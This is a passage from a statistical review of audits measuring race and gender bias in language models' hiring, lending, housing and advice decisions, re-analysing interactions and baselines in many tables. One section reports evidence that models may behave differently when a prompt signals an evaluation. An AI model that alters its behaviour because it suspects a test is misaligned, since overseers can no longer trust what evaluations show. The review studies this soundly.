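| Black men | −5.3 | −6.4 |
| Hispanic women | −4.8 | +0.7 |
| Hispanic men | −3.3 | +0.8 |
| White women | −5.4 | +1.8 |
| White men | −14.9 | −1.6 |
| Gender gap, Black candidates | −0.7 | +8.4 |
| Gender gap, Hispanic candidates | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| Gender gap, White candidates | +9.5 | +3.4 |

If White men were the reference category, the first column would show the other five groups scoring 8.9 to 11.6 points higher. The column instead uses the résumé with the name redacted as the baseline. All six groups scored below it, and White men scored the furthest below by a wide margin.

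"Name Redacted" is itself a cue, so the nameless score isn't necessarily a neutral baseline. The phrase might affect a model's score by suggesting a blind hiring process or an incomplete application. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the finance résumé 3 to 6 points higher with a name than without one, whichever group the name belonged to. ChatGPT's slow version scored the finance résumé lower with a name than without one, and the human resources résumé higher. When the scores for all six groups differ from the nameless score in the same direction, the redaction is probably the cause. Removing a name also leaves other signs of race and gender. Gaebler and colleagues could still predict both quite accurately from applications without names, pronouns or colleges.

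The baseline is also noisy. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the redacted résumé six times, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points, so the baseline average has a standard error of 8.3/√6 = 3.4 points. If that average is 3.4 points too high, all six differences in the first column are 3.4 points too low. The error cancels in the gender gaps and the interaction, because both subtract one group from another.

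Webster tested the interaction with a two-way analysis of variance, which checks in a single test whether the gender gap is the same for all three races. He reports F(2, 102) = 4.02 and p = 0.023 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on this résumé, and F = 3.76 and p = 0.029 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. F compares the variation due to the interaction with the variation left over within groups. The 102 appears to be an error for 66, because scoring each of his 24 first names three times gives 72 scores, and subtracting one for each of the six group means leaves 66. That figure also fits the p-values better.

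He labels these results exploratory, and they are fairly weak. Thirteen systems and three résumés allow 39 such tests, of which about two would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Each group's 12 scores also come from only four names on one résumé, so they contain less information than 12 independent scores. The interaction runs in opposite directions for the two Gemini versions. The gender gap among Black candidates minus the gap among White candidates is −0.7 − 9.5 = −10.2 points for Flash and 8.4 − 3.4 = +5.0 points for Pro. White men fare worst with Flash, and Black men fare worst with Pro.

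A gap of zero can also be misleading, because a model that barely assesses candidates and is poor at telling them apart can look fair. Grok 3 gave the human resources résumé a score of 92 every time, with or without a name, so all its gaps on that résumé were zero. Webster then had it assess two restaurant workers for a job as director of finance. It gave 15 to an ordinary résumé and 92 to one stuffed with finance jargon, including a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital.

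### Models released in 2026

Gao and colleagues asked fourteen models whether to advance candidates to a phone interview, using names from two well-known experiments on human employers. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for the four models released in 2026. If the race test included equal numbers of men and women, the last column is the sum of the first two, by the rule for opposite groups.

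| Model | Black minus White | Women minus men | Black women minus White men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +1.04 | +0.63 | +1.67 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.14 | −0.11 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.67 | +0.18 | +0.85 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.60 | +0.67 | +2.27 |

GPT-5.4-mini looks neutral because neither of its overall gaps is significant, but opposite gender gaps among Black and White candidates could be cancelling each other out. Gao and colleagues compared men with women within each race, then pooled the results. Reporting the gender gap for each race would have been enough to show any interaction.

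Adding the race and gender gaps in the same way is unreliable for some of the older models in the audit. GPT-oss-120b, for example, advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, so the two gaps probably weren't measured under the same conditions.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care. The models rated the applications, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with White names, a difference that would have been just significant as a single test.

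Those 36 comparisons set Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White names, and women against men. None tests the interaction between race and gender. Vohra and Ravikiran estimate that their hiring ratings give 80% power to detect an average race gap of 0.064 points. An interaction between two races and two genders has twice the standard error of that gap, so the same data could detect an interaction of about 0.13 points with the same power. Vohra and Ravikiran have released the raw responses, so other researchers could run the test.

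Their audit also shows how assigning names unevenly can create a false effect. In a side experiment with reworded prompts, Black names appeared to lower ratings by 0.32 points because a scheduling rule had assigned them to weaker applications. Those applications had an average baseline rating of 2.96, against 3.39 for those with White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the reworded prompts made a difference of only about 0.01 points. A similar rule that affected only Black women would create a false interaction between race and gender.

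### Class, age and frequency

A first name can suggest class as well as race and gender. Webster cites research by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis which found that, within a racial group, names common among highly educated mothers signal race less strongly than names common among less educated mothers. A researcher who picks the most recognisably Black names therefore tends to pick names that also suggest a poorer background. If the Black women's names in an audit suggest poverty more strongly than the Black men's names, a penalty for class will look like an interaction between race and gender.

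Wilson and Caliskan publish their full list of names, and some of them signal more than race and gender. The Black men's names include Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, which may also signal religion. A second set of White names includes Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, which suggest someone much older, and lists Elmer as a woman's name.

They created the second set to test whether a name's frequency matters. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, roughly the ratio of White to Black people in the United States. In the second set, the White names were about as frequent as the Black men's names, and the race result reversed. Black names led in 14 of 27 tests and White names in 6.

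Matching names to the population better reflects what real applicants would experience, since White applicants tend to have more common names. Matching names by frequency comes closer to isolating race, but it also replaced Kevin and Sarah with Wilbert and Ethel, so frequency may not be the only reason for the reversal. Wilson and Caliskan used the frequency-matched names only for the overall race and gender tests. The finding that Black men lost to White men in every test therefore comes from comparisons in which the White names were more common.

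The frequencies also differ by gender. Wilson and Caliskan describe the Black women's names as about as frequent as the Black men's, but their own counts don't bear this out. Taking geometric means, so that one very common name can't dominate, a typical name appears this often:

| Group | Typical frequency | White names compared with Black names |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 11.8 million | 5.5 times |
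| Black men | 2.1 million | |
| White women | 11.8 million | 27 times |
| Black women | 0.44 million | |

If the models favour common names, as the reversal suggests, name frequency put Black women at the greatest disadvantage. They still led Black men in 18 of 27 tests, so frequency is unlikely to explain that result and may have made the lead look smaller. However, it could explain some of the 13 tests in which Black women trailed White women.

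### When names create a false interaction

A model can also recognise race more easily in one gender's names. Suppose it deducts 4 points from anyone it identifies as Black, regardless of gender. It recognises 95% of the Black men's names as Black but only 70% of the Black women's, and never mistakes a White name for a Black one. Black men then lose an average of 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 points, and Black women lose 0.70 × 4 = 2.8. The measured interaction is 1 point, although the model treats Black men and Black women identically once it recognises them as Black.

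Misreading gender has a similar effect. Suppose a model gives 4 extra points to candidates it classifies as women. It classifies every White name correctly but only 75% of Black names, giving the rest the opposite gender. The gender gap is then 4 points among White candidates but (0.75 − 0.25) × 4 = 2 among Black candidates, which produces a false interaction of −2. Adding pronouns, as Gaebler and colleagues and Karvonen and Marks did, largely prevents this second error but not the first.

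*Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of résumé summaries, gives men and women of the same race the same surname, so the surname's racial signal can't differ by gender. It also uses 40 first names for each of eight groups.

Researchers have several ways to check names, and most audits use only some of them.

| Audit | First names per group | Steps that help to check or control the signal |
|---|---|---|
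| Wilson and Caliskan | 20 | One surname for everyone; human ratings of how strongly each name signals race; two levels of frequency |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 20 | Pronouns and titles; asked the models to identify race and gender |
| Webster | 4 | Population data on each name; asked the models to identify race and gender |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 | Allowed for differences between names in the regression; repeated the analysis without each name |

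In the audit by Gaebler and colleagues, the models' answers matched the race and gender each name was meant to signal more than 90% of the time in most cases. The exceptions were mainly weaker models that gave no usable answer. Webster's systems identified every name as intended. These checks make the recognition errors above less likely, but an overall figure can't rule out a false interaction. An average of 90% could mean 99% for Black men and 81% for Black women, so an audit that tests an interaction should report recognition rates for each intersectional group. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how their models read the names, and they note that weak recognition could explain some of their small gaps.

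Even when people correctly identify the race that two names signal, one name may signal it more strongly than the other. The ratings that Wilson and Caliskan used capture this difference by measuring how much more strongly people associate a name with one racial group than with the next most likely one. The averages are 1.11 for Black women's names, 1.02 for Black men's, 1.09 for White women's and 0.99 for White men's. These averages are close, so unequal racial signals probably don't explain the reversals in Wilson and Caliskan's audit, unless the models associate names with race very differently than people do.

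The number of names also matters. Suppose scores for different names within a group have a standard deviation of s, and the audit uses k names per group. The choice of names alone then gives the interaction a standard error of √(4 × s²/k) = 2s/√k, however many résumés the researcher adds. If s is 1 point, this standard error is 1 point with four names per group, 0.45 with 20 and 0.32 with 40. For the models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested, s was only 0.004 standard deviations of the score, and dropping any one name moved their main results by no more than 0.02. Individual names evidently mattered little there, but in an audit with four names per group and no such check, one unusual name could account for the interaction.

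## Experiments that state race and gender outright

Some experiments use a *stated label*, such as "a Black woman", in the prompt. Researchers then do not have to wonder whether the model recognised the group from a name, or what else the name suggested. However, few real applications state a person's race and gender this way. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large experiment of this kind, conducted at Anthropic on its Claude 2.0 model.

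The researchers had a language model write questions about whether to approve something for one person, such as a mortgage, a work visa or an organ transplant. They kept 70 questions, all worded so that "yes" was the good outcome for that person. Combining each question with every mix of nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 prompts, and they recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 assigned to "yes" for each one. They analysed the log odds of "yes" because a probability that is already 95% has little room to rise, even if the model favours someone. An increase of 1 in the log odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 95% only to 98%.

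The baseline was a 60-year-old White man. The team chose White and male because these groups were historically privileged, and 60 because it was the average of the ages tested. Relative to this baseline, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-White group, and disfavoured older people.

Tamkin and colleagues' regression let each effect vary from one decision to another but had no term for race and gender combined. Its coefficient for "Black" therefore averages the race gap over all genders and ages. It equals the gap between a 60-year-old Black man and a 60-year-old White man only if the effects of race, gender and age are additive. The researchers list the missing interactions as a limitation, though they had run every combination and could have estimated the interactions from the same data.

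### Eighteen models and three applications

Chupilkin's loan experiment was one of three. In one other, models rated applicants for a final interview for an operations manager's job, and in the third they rated applicants for a one-bedroom apartment. Eighteen models from 12 developers rated 32 profiles ten times in each setting, for a total of 17,280 ratings.

| | Loan | Hiring | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
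| White men without degrees (lowest of eight groups) | 75.87 | 92.71 | 86.62 |
| Black women with degrees (highest) | 78.81 | 96.37 | 90.18 |
| Gap | 2.94 | 3.66 | 3.56 |
| Average effect: women minus men | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Average effect: Black minus White | 0.94 | 1.14 | 1.62 |
| Average effect: degree minus no degree | 1.54 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| Sum of the three average effects | 3.01 | 3.64 | 3.56 |

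The sums nearly match the gaps, but this may not mean that the effects of race, gender and education are purely additive. If women, Black applicants and degree holders are coded as +½ and everyone else as −½, a group's mean is the overall mean, plus each average effect times its code, plus each interaction times the product of the codes involved.

Black women with degrees have +½ three times, and White men without degrees have −½ three times. The product of any two codes is +¼ for both groups, so every two-way interaction cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. The product of all three codes is +⅛ for one group and −⅛ for the other, which leaves

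gap = sum of the three average effects + (three-way interaction) / 4

The three-way interaction is the race-by-gender interaction among degree holders minus the same interaction among people without degrees. From the table, it is about −0.28 points for loans, +0.08 for hiring and zero for housing, give or take 0.08 for rounding. So how race and gender combine hardly depends on education. The similarity between the two education groups doesn't show how strongly race and gender combine, for the same reason that comparing only Black women with White men can't reveal an interaction in a simpler audit.

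The overall means give a little information about the interactions. Averaging the highest and lowest groups cancels the average effects and the three-way interaction, leaving the overall mean plus a quarter of the sum of the three two-way interactions. In hiring, the two groups average 94.54 and all applicants average 94.68, so the three two-way interactions sum to 4 × (−0.14) = −0.56. The sums are +0.20 for loans and −0.44 for housing. Race by gender is only one of the three interactions in each sum, and the other two could be offsetting it.

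A ceiling at 100 would produce a negative total, and 14% of the hiring ratings were exactly 100, while none of the loan ratings were. Only 1.4% of the housing ratings reached 100, so the ceiling probably doesn't fully explain the housing result.

Chupilkin's regressions include the five attributes but no interaction terms, so he did not test whether race and gender interact. The degree should be considered separately, because a lender or employer may consider it relevant. It accounts for about half of the gap for loans, nearly three-fifths for hiring and a third for housing. Averaged over education, Black women score higher than White men by 1.47 points for loans, 1.51 for hiring and 2.34 for housing.

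White men without degrees had the lowest or second-lowest mean in 46 of the 54 combinations of model and setting, so the pattern does not come from a few unusual models. It could still come from the applications, because each setting used only one application in one wording, and all three described strong applicants. The confidence intervals reflect differences between models, so they can't show how the results would change for a weaker applicant.

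### What two tests of the interaction can exclude

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, included a race-by-gender term. They generated résumés for 177 occupations, each with a block stating the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Twenty-nine models each compared 70,800 pairs of candidates with different qualifications and chose one candidate from each pair.

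Twenty of the models had been through *post-training*, the last stage of training, which Gaebler and colleagues suspected of leaving traces of bias. In these models, the interaction between being a woman and being Black was −0.0168 in log odds, with a standard error of 0.0120, which is not significant. The 95% interval runs from about −0.041 to +0.007. The gender gap among White candidates without a disability is 0.1305, so the interaction is unlikely to be more than a third of that gap. In GPT-3.5's résumé scores, the interaction was as large as the average gender effect. These data exclude a comparably large interaction for the average model.

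Individual models may differ, since opposite interactions would cancel out in the average. Based on the pooled figures, a Black woman would be preferred to an equally qualified White man about 55 times in 100.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) ran a much smaller test in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They wrote job advertisements using either inclusive language that welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds or "cultural fit" language that called for polish and a match with the firm's traditions. Six open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, played either a recruiter rating how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate or a job seeker rating their own interest in it, both on a scale from 1 to 10.

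| Role and advertisement | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic | No race stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, inclusive | 7.16 | 8.45 | 8.26 | 8.38 | – |
| Recruiter, cultural fit | 6.16 | 6.25 | 6.69 | 6.41 | – |
| Job seeker, inclusive | 8.11 | 8.48 | 8.43 | 8.52 | 8.18 |
| Job seeker, cultural fit | 7.42 | 6.88 | 7.35 | 7.27 | 7.45 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that cultural-fit language penalises non-White candidates. In the recruiter role, this depends on whether one compares the change in score or the final score. Black candidates lose 2.20 points when the advertisement changes and White candidates lose 1.00, but Black candidates still score slightly higher. They fall behind only in the job-seeker role. In the last column, stating that the job seeker is White changes the score by less than 0.1 points, whereas stating that they are Black raises it by 0.30 with one advertisement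 and lowers it by 0.57 with the other.

The researchers combined race with gender only in the job-seeker role. Within each racial group, the gender gap was at most 0.16 points. The gaps did not differ significantly by race for inclusive advertisements (p = 0.62) or for the others (p = 0.21). The researchers infer that gender neither strengthens nor weakens the effect of race.

That inference needs a confidence interval, which they don't give, but it can be estimated roughly. Each racial group has 120 pairs of answers, a woman's and a man's, from the same model about the same advertisement. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1 point, each gender gap has a standard error of 1/√120 = 0.09. The difference between two independent gaps then has a standard error of 0.13 and a 95% interval of about ±0.25 points. That is nearly 3% of the scale, whereas GPT-3.5's interaction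 was less than 0.5% of its scale. The experiment can therefore rule out a large interaction, of about half a point, but would easily miss one as small as GPT-3.5's.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi suggest another reason for the null result. They chose the advertisements' language for its racial associations, which may have left little room for gender to affect the ratings. The models were also rating a job from the perspective of an imagined applicant, which is a different task from judging an applicant.

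### Can weak recognition of names explain the difference?

When race and gender are stated outright, models have mostly favoured Black applicants. Two audits that used names instead (An, Huang and colleagues; Wilson and Caliskan) found that Black men did worst. Other name audits found small advantages for Black applicants, which makes the contrast between stated labels and names less sharp, but it still needs explaining.

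Models may often fail to infer race from a name. When Tamkin and colleagues repeated their experiment with names and pronouns in place of explicit labels, the advantages for non-White people shrank, and the one for Black people was no longer significant. They also asked human raters which race most people would associate with each name. The raters' answers matched the intended race for every White and Asian name but for only 57.8% of the Black names, and "Jada Williams" was among the ambiguous ones.

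Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked models to infer a user's race, with "unknown" as an option. The prompts contained a note about the user with either a first name or a label, followed by a request for medical, salary or legal advice. GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99% of the Black labels but only 9 to 36% of the Black names, depending on the list of names. For Llama 3.1 the figures were 99% and 5 to 11%. The models in the audit by Gaebler and colleagues identified race from names far more reliably, so recognition seems to depend a good deal on how the researcher asks and what surrounds the name.

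Weak recognition can shrink a gap, which fits the results for Claude 2.0, but it can't reverse one. So it doesn't explain why a name would lower a Black man's score. To do that, the name would have to convey something else that lowers the score, such as a poorer background, and neither audit tested this.

Tonneau and colleagues found that in eight of nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave race gaps in clearly opposite directions. But their cues included dialect and earlier conversations as well as names and labels, and dialect was the cue that most often went in the opposite direction from the majority. Names usually produced little difference between Black and White users. The result is good evidence that cues aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence that names and labels give opposite race gaps.

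### Does the model know it is a test?

Chupilkin's loan prompt describes, for example, a young Black woman who is a citizen of a non-Western country. Real loan files don't describe applicants this way, and a model might treat the prompt as a test for bias and answer accordingly.

Some evidence suggests that models respond differently when a prompt is worded like a test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models to complete sentences about people with traits such as baldness. When the prompt mentioned gender or contained an explicit instruction, the models shifted from "he" towards "they". But asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word" also changes the question, so the shift does not necessarily mean that a model recognised a test.

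*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a cleaner manipulation, though for a bias unrelated to race or gender. In its task, a model's own values can sway its answers about donations. Adding a sentence that told the model the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias. Without that sentence, most models gave little or no sign of suspecting a test.

If hiring works the same way, test recognition should push gaps towards zero, and labels should produce smaller gaps than names. With Claude 2.0, labels produced larger gaps. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no racial gap with simple prompts, and gaps in favour of Black candidates when they added realistic details about an employer. For test recognition to explain the results with labels, it would have to make models actively favour Black applicants, which is possible but which these experiments don't show.

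### What post-training changes

Tamkin and colleagues offered two possible explanations for Claude 2.0's preferences. The people who rated its answers during training may have had different views from the typical American voter, or training meant to counter racism and sexism may have generalised too far. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also raises the second possibility, after finding 22 gender biases across six models, all in favour of women. It says the idea could be tested by comparing a model before and after post-training, or by checking whether women are also favoured in jobs that men usually do.

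The hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues allows both tests. They compared ten *base models*, trained only to predict text, with their post-trained versions. They report that post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large.

But the base models barely responded to anything, including qualifications. The table adds their published coefficients and divides each advantage by the effect of a year of education.

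| | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women's advantage, log odds | 0.026 | 0.126 |
| Black candidates' advantage, log odds | 0.019 | 0.096 |
| Effect of one more year of education, log odds | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Women's advantage, in years of education | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Black candidates' advantage, in years of education | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The advantages hardly changed when measured in years of education, but they grew by 40 to 50% when measured against school and college grades, because grades gained less weight than education did. Much of the fivefold increase therefore seems to come from post-training making the models respond to résumés at all.

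The results by occupation are harder to explain by greater responsiveness alone. In the occupations with the fewest women, the advantage for women was −0.002 in base models and 0.109 after post-training. In those with the most women, it rose from 0.052 to 0.146. If post-training had only made the models more responsive, the gap in male-dominated occupations would have stayed near zero, so post-training apparently introduced an advantage for women there.

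This is the strongest evidence for any of the proposed causes, at least for gender and for stated labels. It doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible. Wang and colleagues found that the safety training data for one model family, Olmo 3, discuss gender and race more often than disability, which the models penalised. That fits their explanation, but they did not test it by retraining a model on different data.

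Post-training may teach models to be careful when race is explicit but leave older stereotypes in place when it is only implied. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found something close to this in Llama 3 70B. They asked the model either to say whether it agreed that "black" goes with negative words, guilt and weapons, or to pair "black" and "white" with such words. Post-training cut explicit agreement from 50% to 8% but raised the share of biased pairings from 64% to 91%.

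When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, only 39% of the post-trained model's pairings were biased against the Black names, below the 50% expected from random pairing. Names evidently triggered the careful behaviour too. The post-trained model also tended to treat "black" in the pairing task as a colour, so the 91% found with "black" and "white" may reflect associations with the colour more than associations with Black people.

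### Stereotypes, newer models and different tasks

VoxDev's suggestion that models absorb stereotypes about Black men from text remains a conjecture. Base models are a natural place to test it, since they have learned from little besides text. The base models tested by Wang and colleagues slightly favoured Black men over White men, and their race-by-gender interaction was −0.0006, with a standard error of 0.0091. This is only weak evidence against the suggestion, because these models responded weakly to everything and were given labels rather than names.

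The age of the models is a better-supported explanation. Gao and colleagues, who used names throughout, found that GPT-3.5-turbo preferred White names but that no model released from July 2024 onward did. Any significant gap in those newer models favoured Black names, by as much as 3.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B. A name in the prompt is therefore not enough to put Black applicants at a disadvantage. However, newer models differ from older ones in many ways, and release date alone can't show which differences mattered.

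A model's age doesn't explain the different results by itself either. In the audit by Gaebler and colleagues, which also used names, GPT-3.5 rated Black applicants for teaching jobs slightly higher than White ones. Post-training for chat may also have little bearing on embedding models like those Wilson and Caliskan studied. In the advertisement experiment, the cue stayed the same, but new wording turned a Black job seeker's lead over a White one into a deficit, which shows how much the task can matter.

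The direction of the racial gap seems to depend more on the model and the task than on whether the prompt uses names or labels. Changing the model or the task has reversed the gap while the cue stayed the same. In the one decision experiment here that tried both cues, switching from labels to names made the gaps smaller but did not change their direction.

### An experiment that could decide

The explanations are hard to separate because the audits differ in several ways at once. They would predict different results in a crossed experiment, which varies each of these differences independently. Researchers would give the same résumés to a base model and its post-trained version, and signal race and gender by name, by label, by both or by neither. They would request a score in some prompts and a choice between candidates in others, and half of all prompts would tell the model that it was being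 evaluated.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Models miss the race in a name | A name with a label gives the same gaps as a label alone |
| Names suggest class or other traits | A name with a label still gives different gaps from a label alone |
| Models recognise a test | The evaluation notice makes the gaps from names resemble those from labels |
| Post-training affects labels more than names | Names and labels give similar gaps in the base model but not in the post-trained one |
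| The task matters, not the cue | Names and labels agree within each task, and the gaps change between tasks |

More than one could be true, which is a reason to cross the conditions instead of testing them one at a time.

Testing whether race and gender interact differently under names and labels would take a large experiment, because the researcher has to subtract one interaction from another. With N independent scores split equally over eight cells (two races, two genders, two cues), the standard error of that difference is √(8 × σ²/(N/8)) = 8σ/√N. This is four times the standard error of the average gender effect, so detecting a difference of the same size takes 16 times as many scores. Using the same résumés in every cell would reduce the noise, but the researcher would still need many names per group.

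Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 the same requests for advice, using either names or explicit labels to indicate Black and White men and women. They analysed race and gender separately, so it remains to be calculated whether the two interact differently when the prompt uses labels instead of names. Their published data may provide part of the answer.

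## Generated text and advice

Some methods of scoring the language in reference letters are about as accurate as guessing. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, looked for *agentic* sentences, which describe someone achieving things or taking charge, and *communal* sentences, which describe someone helping or supporting others. Earlier studies mostly searched for words from a list. On test sentences of these two kinds, a word list was right 47% of the time, and software that rates text as positive or negative was right 52% of the time.

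Wan and Chang instead trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to sort the sentences, and it was right 92% of the time. For training examples, they had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from biographies in both styles, and people checked the results. Every sentence appeared in both versions, so the classifier had little chance to learn to associate "she" with helping. But ChatGPT wrote each example to fit clearly into one style. Real letters also contain sentences that fit neither, such as "She joined the firm in 2019", and the classifier still has to put them in one of the two categories, so its accuracy on real letters is probably lower than 92%.

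Another approach is to make the model's answer so short that there is little to interpret. Kirk and colleagues did this by having GPT-2, a 2019 model, complete a sentence about someone's job. Software then picked out the job titles. It found no job title in about 11% of the sentences that named a group, and the team dropped those sentences.

### A comparison group with no stated race

Kirk and colleagues also ran the prompt with no group at all, as in "The man works as a…". They used this unlabelled man as the reference category in 262 logistic regressions, of which 55, one per job, combined gender with race:

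log odds of the job = a + b(woman) + c(race) + d(woman × race)

Each of the four races, including White, has its own c and d. The coefficient b is the gender gap among people with no stated race. For White people, c compares "the White man" with "the man", and d is the gender gap among people labelled White minus b.

The coefficient for women was significant in 71% of the 55 regressions, compared with about 5% expected by chance alone. The table gives the shares for the other terms.

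| Race stated | Race term, c | Woman × race term, d |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 42% | 29% |
| Black | 55% | 36% |
| Hispanic | 64% | 38% |
| White | 49% | 16% |

Adding "White" before "man" significantly changed the odds of about half the jobs, slightly more than adding "Asian" did. "The man" and "the White man" were therefore not interchangeable in GPT-2's output. One likely reason is that writers seldom mention that a man is White unless his race matters to the story. Kirk and colleagues similarly note that practising a religion is different from being called, for example, a Buddhist in a text.

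Waiting tables is an example of how the results would change if White men were the reference category. Kirk and colleagues counted "waiter" and "waitress" separately. The table combines them into one job, on the assumption that GPT-2 rarely called a man a waitress or a woman a waiter. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Race stated | Men | Women | Gender gap | Minus the unlabelled gap | Minus the White gap |
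|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 14% | 10 | – | −1 |
| White | 6% | 17% | 11 | +1 | – |
| Black | 7% | 18% | 11 | +1 | 0 |
| Hispanic | 7% | 16% | 9 | −1 | −2 |
| Asian | 9% | 14% | 5 | −5 | −6 |

Every racial label made GPT-2 more likely to call a man a waiter. It was 3 percentage points more likely to do so for Black men than for men with no racial label, but only 1 point more likely than for White men, because most of the difference comes from stating a race at all. The published shares are whole percentages, so a difference of a point or two in the last two columns could come from rounding. The gender gap is smaller among Asian people by more than rounding could explain, whichever reference category is used.

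In the regressions, switching the reference category to White men would turn b into the gender gap among White people. This would usually change b little, since the White gap differed significantly from the unlabelled one in only 16% of jobs. The interaction for Black women would become their d minus the d for White women. It would shrink in jobs where both labels shift the gender gap the same way and grow where they shift it in opposite ways. Converting the 36% into a figure for the new reference therefore requires the coefficients for each job, which Kirk and colleagues have posted online.

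"Bias Out-of-the-Box" calls the interactions "highly relevant" to the jobs GPT-2 produced, but they were small, though they turned up often. Adding the term for women raised McFadden's pseudo-R², a standard measure of fit, by an average of 3.2 percentage points, and adding all four interactions raised it by another 0.4 points. With 7,000 prompts for each group, even a small interaction can be statistically significant.

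Kirk and colleagues also conclude that GPT-2 gave women a narrower range of jobs than men, especially when the prompt combined gender with another attribute. The five most common jobs made up 25% of the results for White men, 44% for White women, 29% for Black men and 44% for Black women. If the effects of race and gender simply added, the figure for Black women would be 48%. By this measure, the range was narrower for Black men than for White men, but the same for Black and White women.

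"Bias Out-of-the-Box" (Kirk et al., 2021) found that GPT-2's mix of gender and race within each job was close to American employment data. This comparison can't show whether GPT-2's interactions between gender and race match real ones, because the employment data gave the share of women and the share of each race in a job but not the two combined. The paper assumed that the share of women in a job was the same in every racial group, so its benchmark for Black women included no interaction.

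### When White and male are the default

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) builds on the linguistic idea of an *unmarked* category, which people treat as the default and usually leave unstated, as American writers often do with White people's race. The paper uses "White" and "man" as the defaults because earlier research had found this pattern in web text.

They asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to describe members of 15 groups, formed from five races and three genders, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." Each model wrote 90 descriptions per group. To find the words typical of Black women, the method works in three steps:

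1. Compare the odds of each word in descriptions of Black women with its odds in all descriptions of White people. The other descriptions serve as a prior, which keeps rare words from producing extreme results.
2. Divide the logarithm of that ratio by its standard error to get z.
3. Repeat the comparison with all descriptions of men, and keep only the words with a z above 1.96 both times.

The words for Black women included "strength", "resilience" and "braids". Those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate", and those for Latina women included "vibrant" and "curvaceous". None of the words in the main lists is negative, so scoring for positive or negative tone would not have revealed a problem. Cheng and colleagues argue that flattering words can still reduce a group to a stereotype, and they link the image of the strong Black woman to research on psychological distress.

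The two comparisons can't distinguish an interaction from additive effects. Suppose a word appears in 10% of descriptions of White men, 30% for White women, 30% for Black men and 50% for Black women. Race and gender each add 20 percentage points, so the interaction is zero. The word's average rate is 20% for White people and 20% for men, so with enough descriptions it would pass both tests for Black women. A word that appeared in 50% of descriptions of Black women and 10% of all the others would also pass, though in that case there is an interaction.

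The published lists suggest that many words are of the first kind. Of the 18 significant words for Black women in the main table, 14 are also on the list for Black people or the list for women. The other four are "gravity", "prints", "twists" and "coils". The overlap isn't conclusive, because descriptions of Black women also count towards both of the broader lists. For example, "Latina" is on the list for women, presumably because of descriptions of Latina women.

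Treating White men as the default also hides what is distinctive about them. The main table has separate lists for White people and for men, but the only combined groups in it are women of colour. A reader can't tell whether any words distinguish White men from both White people and men in general. The prompts also label White men explicitly, using "White" and "man" just as they use "Black" and "woman". Testing whether a model's default person is a White man would require descriptions with no stated race or gender, like the unlabelled man in the GPT-2 experiment.

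Cheng and colleagues counted words from a list of stereotypes about Black people, including "tall" and "athletic", and found that GPT-3.5 used them more in descriptions of White people than of Black people. They concluded that the list was missing the stereotypes that mattered, and they give this as one reason to use a method that doesn't rely on a list.

The study also trained a classifier to distinguish each group's descriptions from all the others, including White men's. This check needs no default group and makes the same comparison as a binary contrast. The classifier was right 96% of the time for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5. The study also reports how often each group's descriptions contain "resilient" and "resilience", which is the figure needed to test for an interaction. The words appear mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour, which is better evidence of a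 pattern specific to these groups than the words' presence on the word list.

### What a name is worth in negotiation advice

Salinas and colleagues asked for advice in the form of a number so that they would not have to interpret text. In some prompts, the user wants to buy something from a named person and asks what to offer first, so a higher figure is better for the seller. In others, the user is hiring and asks what salary to offer. They used 42 prompt templates and 40 names, ten for each group, and ran every combination 100 times on GPT-4.

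The table gives the group means, in dollars, for the purchase and hiring prompts that contained no further details.

| Prompt | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 226 | 81 | 86 | 61 | +120 |
| Car | 19,165 | 18,270 | 16,375 | 16,444 | +964 |
| House | 360,700 | 336,275 | 383,590 | 319,690 | −39,475 |
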